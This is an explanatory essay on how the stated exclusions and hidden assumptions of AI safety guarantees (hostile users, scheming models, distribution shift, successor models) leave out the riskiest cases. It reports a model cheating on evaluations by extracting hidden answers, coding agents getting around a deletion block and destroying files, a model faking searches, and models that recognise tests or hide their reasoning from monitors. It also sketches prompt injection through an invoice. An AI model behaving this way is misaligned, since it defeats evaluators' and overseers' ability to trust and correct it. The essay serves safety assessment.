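# Safety guarantees whose stated exclusions cover the cases that matter most

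## What a safety guarantee promises and where it is silent

A safety guarantee for an AI system is a claim that the system will stay within stated limits, such as a robot's minimum distance from the nearest person or the maximum rate at which a chatbot gives dangerous advice. The claim can take the form of a theorem, an error rate with a confidence level, or a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use. AI developers adopted the safety case from older safety-critical industries. The standard definition, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes, limits the claim to "a given application in a given operating environment".

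All guarantees depend on assumptions, which are conditions that must be true for the guarantee to apply to the real system. A guarantee's scope is the set of situations in which all its assumptions hold. Any situation outside the scope is an exclusion, and the guarantee implies nothing about what happens there. A scoped guarantee is one whose scope is narrower than the conditions in which people will use the system. Nearly every guarantee for general-purpose AI is scoped, since nobody can list in advance what people will ask such a system to do.

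*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) says a safety case should state what lies inside the assured boundary, what counts as environment, what is explicitly out of scope, and how the system may change while the claim is in force. In its example, a firm called RobotCorp vouches for its own configured coding agent but not for the underlying Gemini 2.5 model, the internet or its own corporate departments, although the firm's safety case relies on all of them.

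The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) has a glossary that distinguishes reliability, a system's consistent performance "under the conditions for which it was designed", from robustness, its safe behaviour in a wide range of circumstances, including deliberate attack. Because the two words are close in ordinary use, a reader can easily mistake a promise of reliability for a promise of robustness.

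A hypothetical company uses an AI agent, a language model that acts through software tools, to pay invoices and write to suppliers. Before launch, the company ran the agent on 30,000 test tasks, and it caused no harm. The company now states that the agent causes harm in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks, for ordinary tasks, honest users and the current model. If the tests were a fair sample, the results support that figure at the customary 95% confidence. The guarantee excludes suppliers attempting fraud, kinds of task the company never tried, and next year's model.

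### From a result on paper to a fact about the system

*What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) formally states how an abstract guarantee relates to an operational one. The paper is about cyber-physical systems, meaning computer-controlled machinery such as self-driving cars, and draws on a survey of 104 papers. An abstract guarantee is established about a mathematical description of the system, while an operational guarantee is a claim about the real system at work. The relation between them involves four things. In the table, "model" means the mathematical description, not the language model inside an AI agent.

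| Symbol | Meaning in Li and colleagues | Counterpart for the company agent |
|---|---|---|
| m | The model: a design-time description of the system | The supposition that tasks are independent draws with one fixed chance of harm |
| x | Offline material used in the analysis, such as datasets and logs | The records of the 30,000 test tasks |
| w | The real system | The agent as it runs in the company |
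| e | The conditions it meets in operation | The invoices, suppliers, staff and software of a working day |

Write Ĝ for the abstract guarantee, G for the operational one, A for the assumptions, u for all four items together, and read "⊨" as "satisfies". The relation is then:

(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) and (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

If the model and its data have the property (Ĝ), and the assumptions linking the model to the world (A) are true, then the deployed system has the property. For the company agent, a statistician can check Ĝ by doing arithmetic on the test records, but checking A requires someone to look at the invoices.

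Li and colleagues illustrate A with the assumption that what the running system observes follows the same statistical pattern as the data used to build and calibrate the model. This assumption bears on all four items. Observations could also show it to be false, which Li and colleagues insist on. They left out of their survey assumptions such as "we assume the environment behaves reasonably", because no observation could count as a violation. The company's phrase "ordinary tasks" comes uncomfortably close to such an assumption.

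A better proof can strengthen a safety guarantee without making its assumptions any more likely to hold. For instance, the research proposal called Guaranteed Safe AI would produce quantitative guarantees by combining a world model (a mathematical description of how a system's actions affect its surroundings), a safety specification and a verifier. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that those guarantees would still be conditional on the chosen specification and world model.

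Guarantees for agents built on language models have the same structure, with probabilities in place of certainties. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe contracts of the form "if the surroundings satisfy the assumption, the property holds with probability p". They define a certified set of world states in which the agent has permission to act, covering physical layout, sensors, time of day, authorisation and social rules. In their example, a care robot has orders to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18, but Room 15 is closed for a clinical procedure, so the system blocks that part of the plan. If the robot had gone in, every guarantee further down the chain would have lapsed, even if it could move safely around the room.

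### When an assumption is false

A robot may still be safe after its guarantee has lapsed, for reasons that nobody has written down. Under the formula, the property holds if the assumptions are true, but nothing follows if they are false. Li and colleagues call an assumption a "necessary condition" for a guarantee to hold, but their formula shows only that the assumption is necessary for inferring that the system is safe, not for the system to be safe.

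METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. The measurement assumes that the model solves the tasks as set, but Sol often cheated, in one case by extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The horizon was about 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours (95% interval 13 to 11,400) if it excluded the cheating attempts. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement, but it also did not infer that Sol was dangerous. It judged from other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and from the long-term trend in AI capabilities that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research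 tasks. That judgement also depends on assumptions about OpenAI's scores and the trend.

A finished safety argument can also have inadequate evidence for a conclusion that may still be right. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined Anthropic's case that its model Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker one, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The case relied mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic staff. On the key question, the lowest probability they could choose was "unlikely", defined as anything under 50%. METR found the evidence inadequate but agreed with the conclusion, because its own tests supported it and months of public use had produced no credible report of the model automating a risky field of science.

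Assuming that an agent is safe in cases its guarantee doesn't cover is the opposite mistake, and probably the more dangerous one. If the company's 30,000 tests included no fraudulent suppliers, their clean record is not evidence either way about whether the agent resists fraud, so someone has to find that out by other means.

### Three exclusions that recur

AI safety guarantees tend not to cover adversarial behavior by people or by the model itself, inputs unlike those tested, or systems more capable than the one studied.

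The first case is a deliberate attack. Suppose a supplier hides an instruction in the small print of an invoice, and the company's agent obeys it and sends the payment to a stranger's account. Average failure rates are a poor guide to attacks because the attacker chooses the input. A trick that would appear by chance in one invoice in a million will be in every invoice the attacker sends.

The model may also be the hostile party. An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims its developers did not intend, and it schemes when it behaves well under observation in order to pursue hidden aims later. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) uses "scheming" more broadly, for any covert misalignment, and includes coding agents that got around a block on deleting files and destroyed important ones. An agent that schemed in the narrower sense could pass all 30,000 of the company's tests because they were tests.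 The company's figure therefore depends on the agent being honest, but the company stipulated honesty only for users.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, showed OpenAI's GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from traditional evaluations as evaluations, but only 5.38% of the real ones. A model may have this ability, called evaluation awareness, without acting on it. In alignment tests, the model treated the situation as a test in its written reasoning in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples. An evaluator who wants a clean result still has to assume something about how candid the model is. When METR assessed an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it relied on OpenAI's statement that training had given the model no incentive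 to hide relevant information, and told readers that it had not verified this.

Unfamiliar inputs can arise without anyone intending harm. Suppose the company opens an office in Osaka, and an agent tested on typed English invoices starts to receive handwritten Japanese ones. This is called distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a system was trained or tested on and those it receives in use. Williams and colleagues list new applications, world events, new third-party tools and the season among its causes. The agent might read Japanese handwriting very well, but the 30,000 tests are no evidence either way.

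A guarantee may also not cover a more capable system, as when the company replaces the model inside its agent with a successor that can write and run its own programs, but leaves the old figure on its website. METR guarded against this in its review of Anthropic's case with a footnote that restricts the verdict to Opus 4.6 and less capable models, which excludes Claude Mythos Preview. Developers spend most of their effort building more capable models, which such a guarantee excludes. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) raises this point against Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the abilities needed to cause severe harm by scheming. Some of those abilities, such as a model's awareness of its own situation, also make a product more useful, so the developer will be working to add abilities that the safety case requires the model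 to lack. An upgrade can also break the other assumptions, because people give a stronger model new kinds of task and it may be better at hiding things.

All of this appears in the closest real counterpart to the company's statement, a study by Williams and colleagues at OpenAI. They took the opening parts of real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, had an unreleased model write the next reply, and counted misbehaviour in 20 categories to forecast its rates after release. They then counted again in live traffic once the model was released. Across four releases they analysed about 1.3 million conversations, and the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. They openly state that the estimates are conditional on the sampled traffic and are not evidence of robustness to a sudden jump in model capabilities. They also note that detecting deceptive behaviour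 often relies on the model's reasoning to reveal its intent, which a later model might learn to obscure.

Their worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and found 35.2. If a company had used that forecast to promise fewer than 1 case in 10,000, the limit would have looked generous at almost six times the predicted rate, but the real rate would have been about three and a half times the limit. The behaviour is minor, but the cause is more worrying. No attacker was involved, and a change in the conversations explained little of the error. The researchers trace it mainly to differences between their test set-up and the live product. So a guarantee can also fail because of an assumption about the test itself, which a list of exclusions covering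 hostile users, odd inputs and stronger models would miss.

Even within its scope, the company's promise of a rate just under 1 in 10,000 allows nearly 100 harmful tasks in a million. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* warns more generally that very small failure rates add up under repeated use. Outside that scope, the promise sets no limit on harm, and a buyer can't tell from the number where most of the danger lies.

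The wording of a guarantee also matters, and real documents are often imprecise. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case found that its headline claim was very broad and the argument for it narrower. They could not tell whether the claim covered harm from mistakes, or human misuse combined with scheming, or whether "internal deployment" extended to all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework a score of 10% for justifying its exclusions, because the developer had left out loss of control and automated AI research without giving a reason. Anyone who has to rely on the company's figure, or draft the next one, needs to know how much such a statement is worth and how the company should write it.

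## Listing the assumptions, stated and unstated

A written guarantee usually names a few of its assumptions and leaves readers to find the rest. They can do so in four steps:

1. Collect the conditional phrases in the text.
2. Trace each step from the evidence to the claim, and ask what would break it.
3. Sort the results by subject, and look for subjects with nothing under them.
4. Remove each assumption in turn, and see what remains of the claim.

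### From phrases to hidden premises

Searching only for the word "assume" misses many assumptions, because writers attach conditions to claims in other ways. When Li and colleagues searched engineering papers for assumptions, they also looked for "under", "given", "subject to", "provided that", "holds when" and "if … then". They recorded what would happen if each assumption failed, where the paper included it. AI safety documents also use phrases such as "in scope", "intended use" and "internal deployment". A single adjective can also limit a claim, as "ordinary" does in the company's statement about its invoice agent, where it excludes more than any other word.

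Some assumptions are never stated, and people notice them only when someone writes out the argument. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) makes this point about safety standards. An auditor can check every document a standard requires, but the argument that those documents show the system is safe stays implicit. If the standard's writers assumed that safety functions are simple and behave much the same in every situation, a self-driving car could violate that assumption and still pass every check.

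The outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case shows how much a single step can hide. DeepMind argued that a misaligned model would need the stealth of the most skilled humans to cause severe harm, since ordinary oversight already stops all but the most skilled employees. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* finds three premises in that comparison:

- Ordinary oversight has been enough to prevent severe harm by insiders.
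- AI agents will get oversight at least as close as employees get.
- AI systems resemble people in the respects that matter for oversight.

DeepMind's paper established none of these assumptions. Against the claim about insiders, the reviewers cite two accidents. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, but CrowdStrike's update cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. Accidents are weak evidence about how well oversight catches saboteurs, but they do show that a harmful change needs no stealth if it goes through the normal channel and nobody stops it.

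Two of the reviewers worked through the whole argument this way, each taking one branch and then criticising the other's results. They listed 20 doubts, ten of which DeepMind had already noted. One new doubt was that DeepMind had mainly tested the model alone, while employees would use it with tools, monitors and other software. Another was that a model that lacks awareness of its own situation might not need it, because its prompt could contain the relevant facts.

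Useful headings for sorting the assumptions are the mathematical model, the environment, people, sensors, learned components, attackers and time. An empty heading is a reason to look again for unstated assumptions. If the list for a delivery robot's guarantee has twelve assumptions about the mathematical model and none about sensors, the guarantee probably depends on an unstated assumption that the cameras work.

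Removing an assumption shows how much of the claim depends on it. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) proves that a network of AI agents will finish after a limited number of attempts, even if an agent late in the chain can send work back to an earlier one for repair. The proof needs a single repair budget for the whole network. If each agent had its own, two agents could send each other back to work forever, because a repair restores budgets that earlier attempts had used up.

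The same researchers checked their own work and found six limits that they had stated openly but never enforced, including one in the hypothesis of one of their propositions. A reader should therefore also ask what makes each assumption true, even when the guarantee states it.

### Vacuity

A conditional claim is vacuously true if its condition never occurs. Suppose none of the company's 30,000 test invoices was fraudulent. The company could then truthfully advertise that its agent had resisted every attempted fraud in testing, even though the agent had never faced one.

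Vacuity is a familiar problem in model checking, in which software examines every possible run of a system's mathematical description to see whether a requirement always holds. When a requirement fails, the tool produces a run that violates it, but when one passes, most tools give no further evidence, so a mistake in the requirement can go unnoticed. *Enhanced Vacuity Detection in Linear Temporal Logic* (Armoni, Fix and colleagues, 2003) illustrates this with the requirement that every request is eventually followed by a grant, written G(request → F grant), where G means "at all times" and F means "now or at some later time".

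Two small systems satisfy it. One sits idle for ever, and the other cycles through idle, request and grant.

| Check | Always idle | Idle, request, grant, repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Does G(request → F grant) hold? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it still hold with "grant" replaced by something impossible? | Yes | No |
| Can a request ever occur? | No | Yes |

The idle system would pass no matter what the requirement promised after a request, so its pass is not evidence that it can grant anything. Either of the last two checks exposes the problem. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) traces the idea to work from 1994 that called it "antecedent failure". Armoni and colleagues quote a verification group at IBM, which found that about 20% of specifications typically passed vacuously in the first runs on a new hardware design. The group said these passes always pointed to a real problem in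 the design, the specification or the environment.

Requests could occur in the idle system but happen not to. Other conditions can never be met. Programmers write {P} C {Q} for the claim that if an input satisfies P and the program C finishes, the output satisfies Q. As *VerusEval* (2026) points out, this claim holds for every program if P can never be true or Q is always true.

A translation error can produce an impossible condition. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes a problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad shortlist about an endless word that repeats with a certain minimal period. The version written for the proof checker Lean required, in effect, that shifting the word by zero places change it. That is impossible, so an AI model derived a contradiction from the hypotheses and "proved" the theorem without doing any of the mathematics. Lean correctly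 accepted the proof, because anything follows from a contradiction.

Assumptions can also contradict each other even when each looks reasonable alone. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a formal statement about the zeros of certain mathematical functions that had passed a check of its meaning, even though two of its hypotheses could not both be true. The project now replaces a theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and reruns the proof. If the proof still works, it never depended on the conclusion, most likely because the hypotheses are contradictory. A reader can test an argument in ordinary language the same way, by replacing "the agent is safe" with something absurd and checking whether any step fails.

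A program can pass verification without any statement of what its result should be. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 solve short programming problems in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. On one benchmark, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the 1,640 programs. Only 5.3% of the accepted programs contained a statement of what the result should be, and 1.9% had one that referred to a separate specification. The verifier had still checked other properties, such as whether the programs would terminate. The researchers caution that a result statement can be meaningful without referring to a separate specification, and that the example in their prompt, taken from an earlier study, contained no result statement. But a buyer who read "99.1% verified" would probably assume that the verifier had proved the answers correct.

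Checks on AI agents can be vacuous too. Bhardwaj and colleagues found 47 checks in their own catalogue that would pass if what they were meant to check was missing, all in code that had already shipped and passed review. An agent could pass such a check by deleting a file instead of fixing it. Another check was supposed to catch invented legal citations, but its search pattern was built from a list of known cases, so it skipped any invented case from a series of law reports that was not on the list.

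The simplest check for the company is to count how many of a week's real tasks meet every condition in the guarantee. If none do, the guarantee is vacuous, however good the testing was. The company should also define "ordinary" before looking at the results, so that staff can't later excuse a failure by calling the task unusual.

### What engineers leave unstated

The survey by Li and colleagues is the best available evidence of which assumptions engineers write down. It covers 104 papers on cyber-physical systems published between 2014 and 2024: 43 on verification, 36 on control and 25 on runtime assurance (checking and correcting a system while it operates). The team skipped papers with no obvious guarantee.

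They extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees using grounded theory, a social science method in which researchers build their categories from the material. They first marked every passage that contained a guarantee, a supporting assumption or the consequence of a violation, and tried to write each assumption as a formula. They then developed a set of tags on a pilot batch, refined it until the definitions no longer overlapped, and applied it to the whole collection. There were 9 tags for guarantees and 14 for assumptions, which they later grouped into four categories. Because a passage could receive several tags, the assumptions received 637 in total, and the percentages below are shares of those tags, not of the 423 assumptions.

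| Category | Share of tags | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling | 53.8% | How the mathematical description simplifies the system, how faithful it is, properties of neural networks |
| External constraints | 19.0% | Surroundings, human behaviour, faults and tampering, simulators and other fixed tools |
| Physical | 18.7% | Physics, limits of motors, starting state, timing |
| Sensing and perception | 8.5% | Sensor noise, lost measurements, reliability of learned object detection |

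Safety was the most common kind of guarantee, with 27% of the guarantee tags. Perception made up a smaller share of the assumptions behind safety guarantees than behind performance or feasibility guarantees, even though a moving machine can hardly be safe if it misses an obstacle. Li and colleagues suggest that many analyses take accurate sensing for granted. One paper in the survey instead states its sensing assumption. It proves its system safe only if no more than a set number of measurements go missing in any window of a given length, a condition an engineer can check against a sensor log.

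Assumptions about neural networks were also rare, although these machines commonly use them. The few were mostly about training, or about a limit on how sharply a network's output can change when its input changes slightly. Most papers treated the network as just another mathematical function. If a guarantee in one of those papers failed, it would be hard to tell whether the network was the cause.

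The survey makes it likely that many guarantees depend on sensors and networks in ways their authors never wrote down, but it doesn't prove this of any particular guarantee. Some sensing assumptions may be counted under "system abstraction", the largest tag with 35.5% of the total, which Li and colleagues admit could become a catch-all. They think their choice of papers probably over-represents modelling and verification, and that page limits may explain some omissions. They did the coding themselves and coded 10–20% of the material twice as a check, but don't report how often the two codings agreed. Only 1% of the guarantee tags concern security, but the survey left out research on security, human interaction and real-time scheduling, so it can't show whether engineers neglect attackers.

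The survey is about machines like cars and robots, but developers of frontier AI show signs of the same gap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies on, among other things, whether they state the assumptions behind their measures against losing control of a model. Ten scored 10% or less. Google DeepMind scored highest, with 50%, for acknowledging that such measures depend on assumptions, for instance about what a model is inclined to do. It did not list the assumptions behind any particular measure. The scores cover only published documents, so a company may have a better list that is unpublished.

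### The company agent's list

The company explicitly limits its claim to ordinary tasks, honest users and the current model. Its evidence is the test task records, none marked as harmful. To get from those records to the claim, a reader has to assume that the graders noticed any harm, that the tasks were separate trials and resembled real work, and that the agent would behave the same way with real money. Sorting the assumptions by subject shows a gap under "environment", because the company promises to keep the same model but doesn't mention the payment system, the agent's permissions or its written instructions.

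| Assumption | Subject | In the statement? | What remains without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real tasks are of the kinds tested | Environment | Yes, as "ordinary tasks" | No limit on harm in new kinds of task |
| Staff who instruct the agent are honest | People | Yes, as "honest users" | No limit for tasks that a dishonest employee sets |
| Suppliers do not try to deceive the agent | Attackers | Unclear, since a supplier may not count as a user | No limit for invoices written to deceive it |
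| The model stays the same | Learned components, time | Yes, as "the current model" | A figure for a model no longer in use |
| The surrounding software, permissions and instructions stay the same | Environment, time | No | A figure for an earlier set-up |
| The tests were independent draws from the real mix of tasks | Mathematical model | No | A weaker limit, or none |
| The graders noticed every harm | Sensors | No | A weaker limit |
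| The agent behaves in use as it does in tests | Learned components | No | A figure for the agent's conduct under test only |

The statement leaves out four of the eight assumptions, and whether it includes the one about suppliers depends on how a lawyer would read "users". The assumption about the surrounding software matters because differences between the test set-up and the live product were the main cause of OpenAI's worst forecast for GPT-5.4.

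The company's limit assumes that the tests are independent and that the graders catch every harmful outcome. If the true rate of harm is p, the chance of seeing no harm in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, which for 30,000 tests gives the company's figure of 1 in 10,000. Suppose the testers had written only 3,000 tasks and made ten versions of each by changing the names and amounts. If the agent always treated the ten versions alike, the company would have only 3,000 independent tests, and the limit would rise to 1 in 1,000. If instead all 30,000 tests were independent but the graders noticed only half of all harmful outcomes, the limit would double to 2 in 10,000.

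Tests that nearly duplicate each other are a realistic worry. DeepMind used eleven tests of whether a model understands its own situation, and the outside reviewers found that nine of them depended on whether the model notices that it must change a configuration file to finish its task. They estimated that the eleven amounted to about three distinct tests.

### How the procedure fails

A careful reader will find more than eight assumptions. For example, the company's guarantee also depends on the agent downloading correct exchange rates, the server's clock being right, and scanned invoices being legible. In a list of fifty such assumptions, the one about behaviour under test is easy to overlook. Li and colleagues dealt with this problem by discarding trivial assumptions, such as that all variables are well defined. But someone still has to judge which assumptions are trivial, and that judgement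 is easiest to get wrong when an assumption has not yet failed.

Automated tools can likewise give users too many results. In *Vacuity in practice*, Ben-David, Copty and colleagues note that engineers did not regard every vacuity found in practical applications as a problem, so a user could wait a long time for results of no interest. This seems to conflict with the IBM group's experience that vacuous passes always mattered. The definition of vacuity has changed since the IBM group's work, and newer versions probably cover more harmless cases.

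A long list of assumptions can still be incomplete. When the reviewers of DeepMind's safety case reread the notes from their first reading at the end of the project, they found several significant doubts that six weeks of structured analysis had not developed further. One was that a model doesn't need stealth if nobody is monitoring it effectively. How much a reviewer spotted on first reading also clearly depended on experience with AI and safety assurance, so two people who follow the same steps will produce different lists. The reviewers recommend that people work alone before comparing notes, so that the group doesn't settle too early on the same few worries.

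Even a complete list doesn't show which assumptions matter most. The reviewers' 20 doubts include, in the same format, a complaint that DeepMind's human comparison scores were few and noisy and a doubt about whether a model needs to understand its situation at all to cause severe harm. Better data would settle the first, but the second calls the structure of the argument into question.

Removing assumptions one by one helps only a little, because it shows how much of the claim depends on each assumption, not how likely the assumption is to fail or how much damage would follow. Without correct exchange rates, the company has no guaranteed limit on how often its agent pays foreign suppliers the wrong amount. If the agent might behave differently in use than in tests, there is no guaranteed limit on harm in any real task. Judged only by how much of the claim is lost, the second gap looks somewhat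 wider than the first but similar in kind. But an accountant can usually recover an overpayment, whereas an agent that behaves well only under test may do something irreversible when it gets the chance.

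## Comparing the exclusions with the main risk scenarios

A reader can check whether a guarantee covers the cases that matter by comparing its assumptions with a list of risk scenarios, which describe ways the system could cause serious harm. The reader can make a table with a row for each scenario and a column for each assumption, and put a cross wherever the scenario would make the assumption false. The guarantee does not cover any scenario with at least one cross in its row.

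It is best to write the rows first, with help from people who have not read the guarantee. The company's treasurer, its fraud investigators and whoever looks after the payment software will each think of losses that the others miss. Whoever wrote the guarantee will mostly think of losses that the tests would have caught. Each row should name a cause and the damage that results. "Fraud" is too vague to mark, because the answer depends on whether a supplier or an employee commits it.

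Each cell shows whether the assumption would still be true if the scenario happened. A question mark means the answer depends on details nobody has settled, and it counts as a cross until somebody settles them.

| Risk scenario | Tested kinds of task | Honest staff | Honest suppliers | Same model | Same set-up | Graders notice harm | Same conduct in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent misreads a digit and overpays a regular supplier | | | | | | | |
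| A supplier hides an instruction in an invoice, and the agent pays a stranger | ? | | ✗ | | | | |
| An employee has the agent pay a firm that he secretly owns | ? | ✗ | | | | | |
| The Osaka office sends handwritten invoices, and the agent gets the amounts wrong | ✗ | | | | | | |
| An update switches the payment system from cents to dollars, and the agent pays a hundred times too much | | | | | ✗ | | |
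| A successor model writes a program that pays every open invoice twice | ? | | | ✗ | ? | | |
| The agent adds a small needless fee to thousands of payments, each of which looks right on its own | | | | | | ✗ | |
| An agent that behaved well under test empties an account when it gets the chance | | | | | | | ✗ |

The table has no column for the company's listed assumption that the tests were independent draws from the real mix of tasks, because no future event can change how the testers worked. If that assumption is false, the figure is unreliable in every row.

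Seven of the eight rows fall outside the scope, including those in which a thief gets the money or the agent empties an account. The only row inside it is the misread digit, which a phone call to the supplier would probably put right. The number of excluded rows doesn't measure risk, since one row could be split into three. Measuring risk requires a likelihood and a severity for each row, which together give the covered share, the fraction of total expected harm that arises inside the scope. But the table already shows which cases the company should work on. Tests with invoices from hired fraudsters would give it some evidence about dishonest suppliers, while testing another 30,000 ordinary invoices would not remove any of the crosses.

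The company may simply have been careless, but dangers and exclusions coincide in careful work too, for several separate reasons.

### Ordinary cases supply the evidence

Even sound testing gives only a loose limit on the failure rate in rare cases, and the worst cases are usually rare. Suppose one in 10,000 of the company's real invoices is fraudulent. Its 30,000 tests, if they were a faithful sample, would include about three frauds. If the agent resisted all three, the company could say with 95% confidence only that the agent falls for fewer than 63% of frauds. For honest invoices, where less can go wrong, the same tests support a limit of about 1 in 10,000.

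Proofs are similarly biased toward regular situations, because a mathematician has to describe a situation formally before proving anything about it, and regular situations are easier to describe. For example, a well-known result about when an AI would let a person switch it off assumes that the person chooses rationally and isn't tired or deceived.

Since the early 1990s, for example, large banks have summarised the danger in their trading positions as value at risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed only with a stated probability over a stated period. If a bank's one-day value at risk at 1% is $50 million, it should lose more than that on about one trading day in a hundred. The figure doesn't limit how much more, so a bank that would lose $55 million on such a day can report the same value at risk as one that would lose $5 billion.

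In *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, O'Brien and Szerszen (2014) compared five large US banks' daily VaR figures with their trading results from the early 2000s through the financial crisis that began in 2007. Three of the banks used a standard method that applies past price movements to current positions. All five used between one and five years of past prices, so after a long calm period their figures mainly reflected calm markets.

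O'Brien and Szerszeń (2017), in *An evaluation of bank measures for market risk*, found that over the whole period, the rate of losses beyond the threshold was statistically indistinguishable from the promised 1% at four of the five banks. But almost all of those losses occurred during the crisis, when three banks exceeded their thresholds on 2.7% to 4% of days and the other two on 5% and 10%. Before the crisis, the thresholds were too cautious, averaging roughly twice the level needed for a 1% rate. During the crisis, the two worst banks' thresholds averaged no more than 30% of the level needed. After the crisis, the thresholds were too cautious again.

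A better statistical method would have helped somewhat. O'Brien and Szerszen also tried one that updates its volatility forecast every day from the bank's own recent results. Losses still breached the threshold too often during the crisis, but the breaches no longer came in clusters. They then estimated the average loss on days beyond the threshold, which value at risk leaves out. Those estimates were reasonably close before the crisis but too low during it, when a bank would most have wanted accurate ones.

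### Dangerous cases are unsafe to test

The company could test its agent against fraud using fake invoices and money. It would have more trouble testing whether the agent would empty an account if it could, because the only fully convincing test is to give the agent a real chance to do so.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, calls the general problem "generalization without room for mistakes". He is concerned with AI systems that might escape human control, and he uses "dangerous inputs" to mean situations in which an attempt to escape could succeed. Developers have to train and test a system on safe inputs. If they then rely on its motives to make it turn down a real opportunity to escape, they learn whether those motives are good enough only when the opportunity arises, and they can't try again after a full loss of control. An early success is some evidence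 that the method works, but each new set of dangerous inputs is another first attempt.

Carlsmith describes five difficulties that make this worse:

- Even on safe inputs, people may not be able to tell good behaviour from bad. A trainer who rewards a lie, having taken it for the truth, may teach the system to lie.
- Developers may recognise bad behaviour and still be unable to train it away. They know a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to break its rules) when they see one, but they have not managed to make models immune.
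- Some safe inputs are out of reach. Nobody can show a system a world in which someone has really cured cancer, or run thousands of trials of a task that takes many months. And as systems grow more capable, fewer inputs are safe, because the system has harmful options in more places.
- The system may be working to mislead the people who test it.
- Developers understand too little of what happens inside current systems to predict from that how they will behave in new situations.

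The company's table contains small versions of some of these scenarios, in the columns about graders, tested tasks and conduct in use. The company faces a milder problem, mostly because it can lose a payment and try again.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had put the argument more starkly in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He wrote that developers would have to solve the problem on the "first critical try", and MIRI's edited version attributes practically all of the danger to this requirement. Yudkowsky accepts that developers can learn a lot from weaker systems, but he thinks that some problems will first appear at dangerous levels of ability and that others will return after seeming to be fixed. For instance, while an AI has no realistic way to replace its programmers, they have little chance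 to see what it would do if it had one. Researchers could try to produce such problems early in the laboratory, but they would have to foresee all the serious ones and find solutions that still worked later.

Yudkowsky says he would settle for a powerful system with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people, so he is not asking for certainty. He also thinks people could solve the problem with a century of work and unlimited retries. His pessimism is therefore about how much evidence people can gather before they need it, and most of the replies to him address that point.

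Testers could try to get around this problem by making an AI believe that it has a real opportunity when it doesn't. Carlsmith thinks this would help a great deal if it worked, but he would not rely on it, because an AI smarter than its testers might realize that the opportunity is fake. GPT-5.2 is good at spotting traditional evaluations, which adds to this concern.

### How far the replies go

A system has to be safe in the dangerous situations it will actually meet, not in every situation anyone can imagine. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, written shortly before he joined Anthropic, Carlsmith compares this with software that recognises cats in photographs. It can misread specially altered pictures that would not fool a person, yet it is reliable enough for everyday use, including on pictures unlike those in its training. An AI with rather alien motives might refuse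 to seize power just as reliably, even if it behaved strangely on some inputs that never arise.

He concedes that the comparison sets aside systems that deliberately mislead their testers, and that a system that might destroy the world has to meet a far higher standard than a cat detector. He also says that relying on strange, smarter-than-human systems to reject power seems extremely dangerous, even if it might work. For the company, his reply is reassuring about Osaka, since the agent needs to read only the handwriting of the company's actual suppliers. It helps much less against fraud, because the attacker decides which invoices the agent sees.

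A different reply is that capability may grow in small steps, with a check at each. Carlsmith argues that each generation only has to be safe enough to help with the next, so people need not build one system that stays safe all the way to vastly superhuman ability. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* (2025), a response to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes how this might go. Developers start with agents they can trust on research tasks that would take a human expert twelve months, and ask them to build an agent that is trustworthy on 24-month tasks. Several of the older agents could work together to grade the more capable new one. They could also train it on hard forecasting questions from the past, using answers that they know and it does not.

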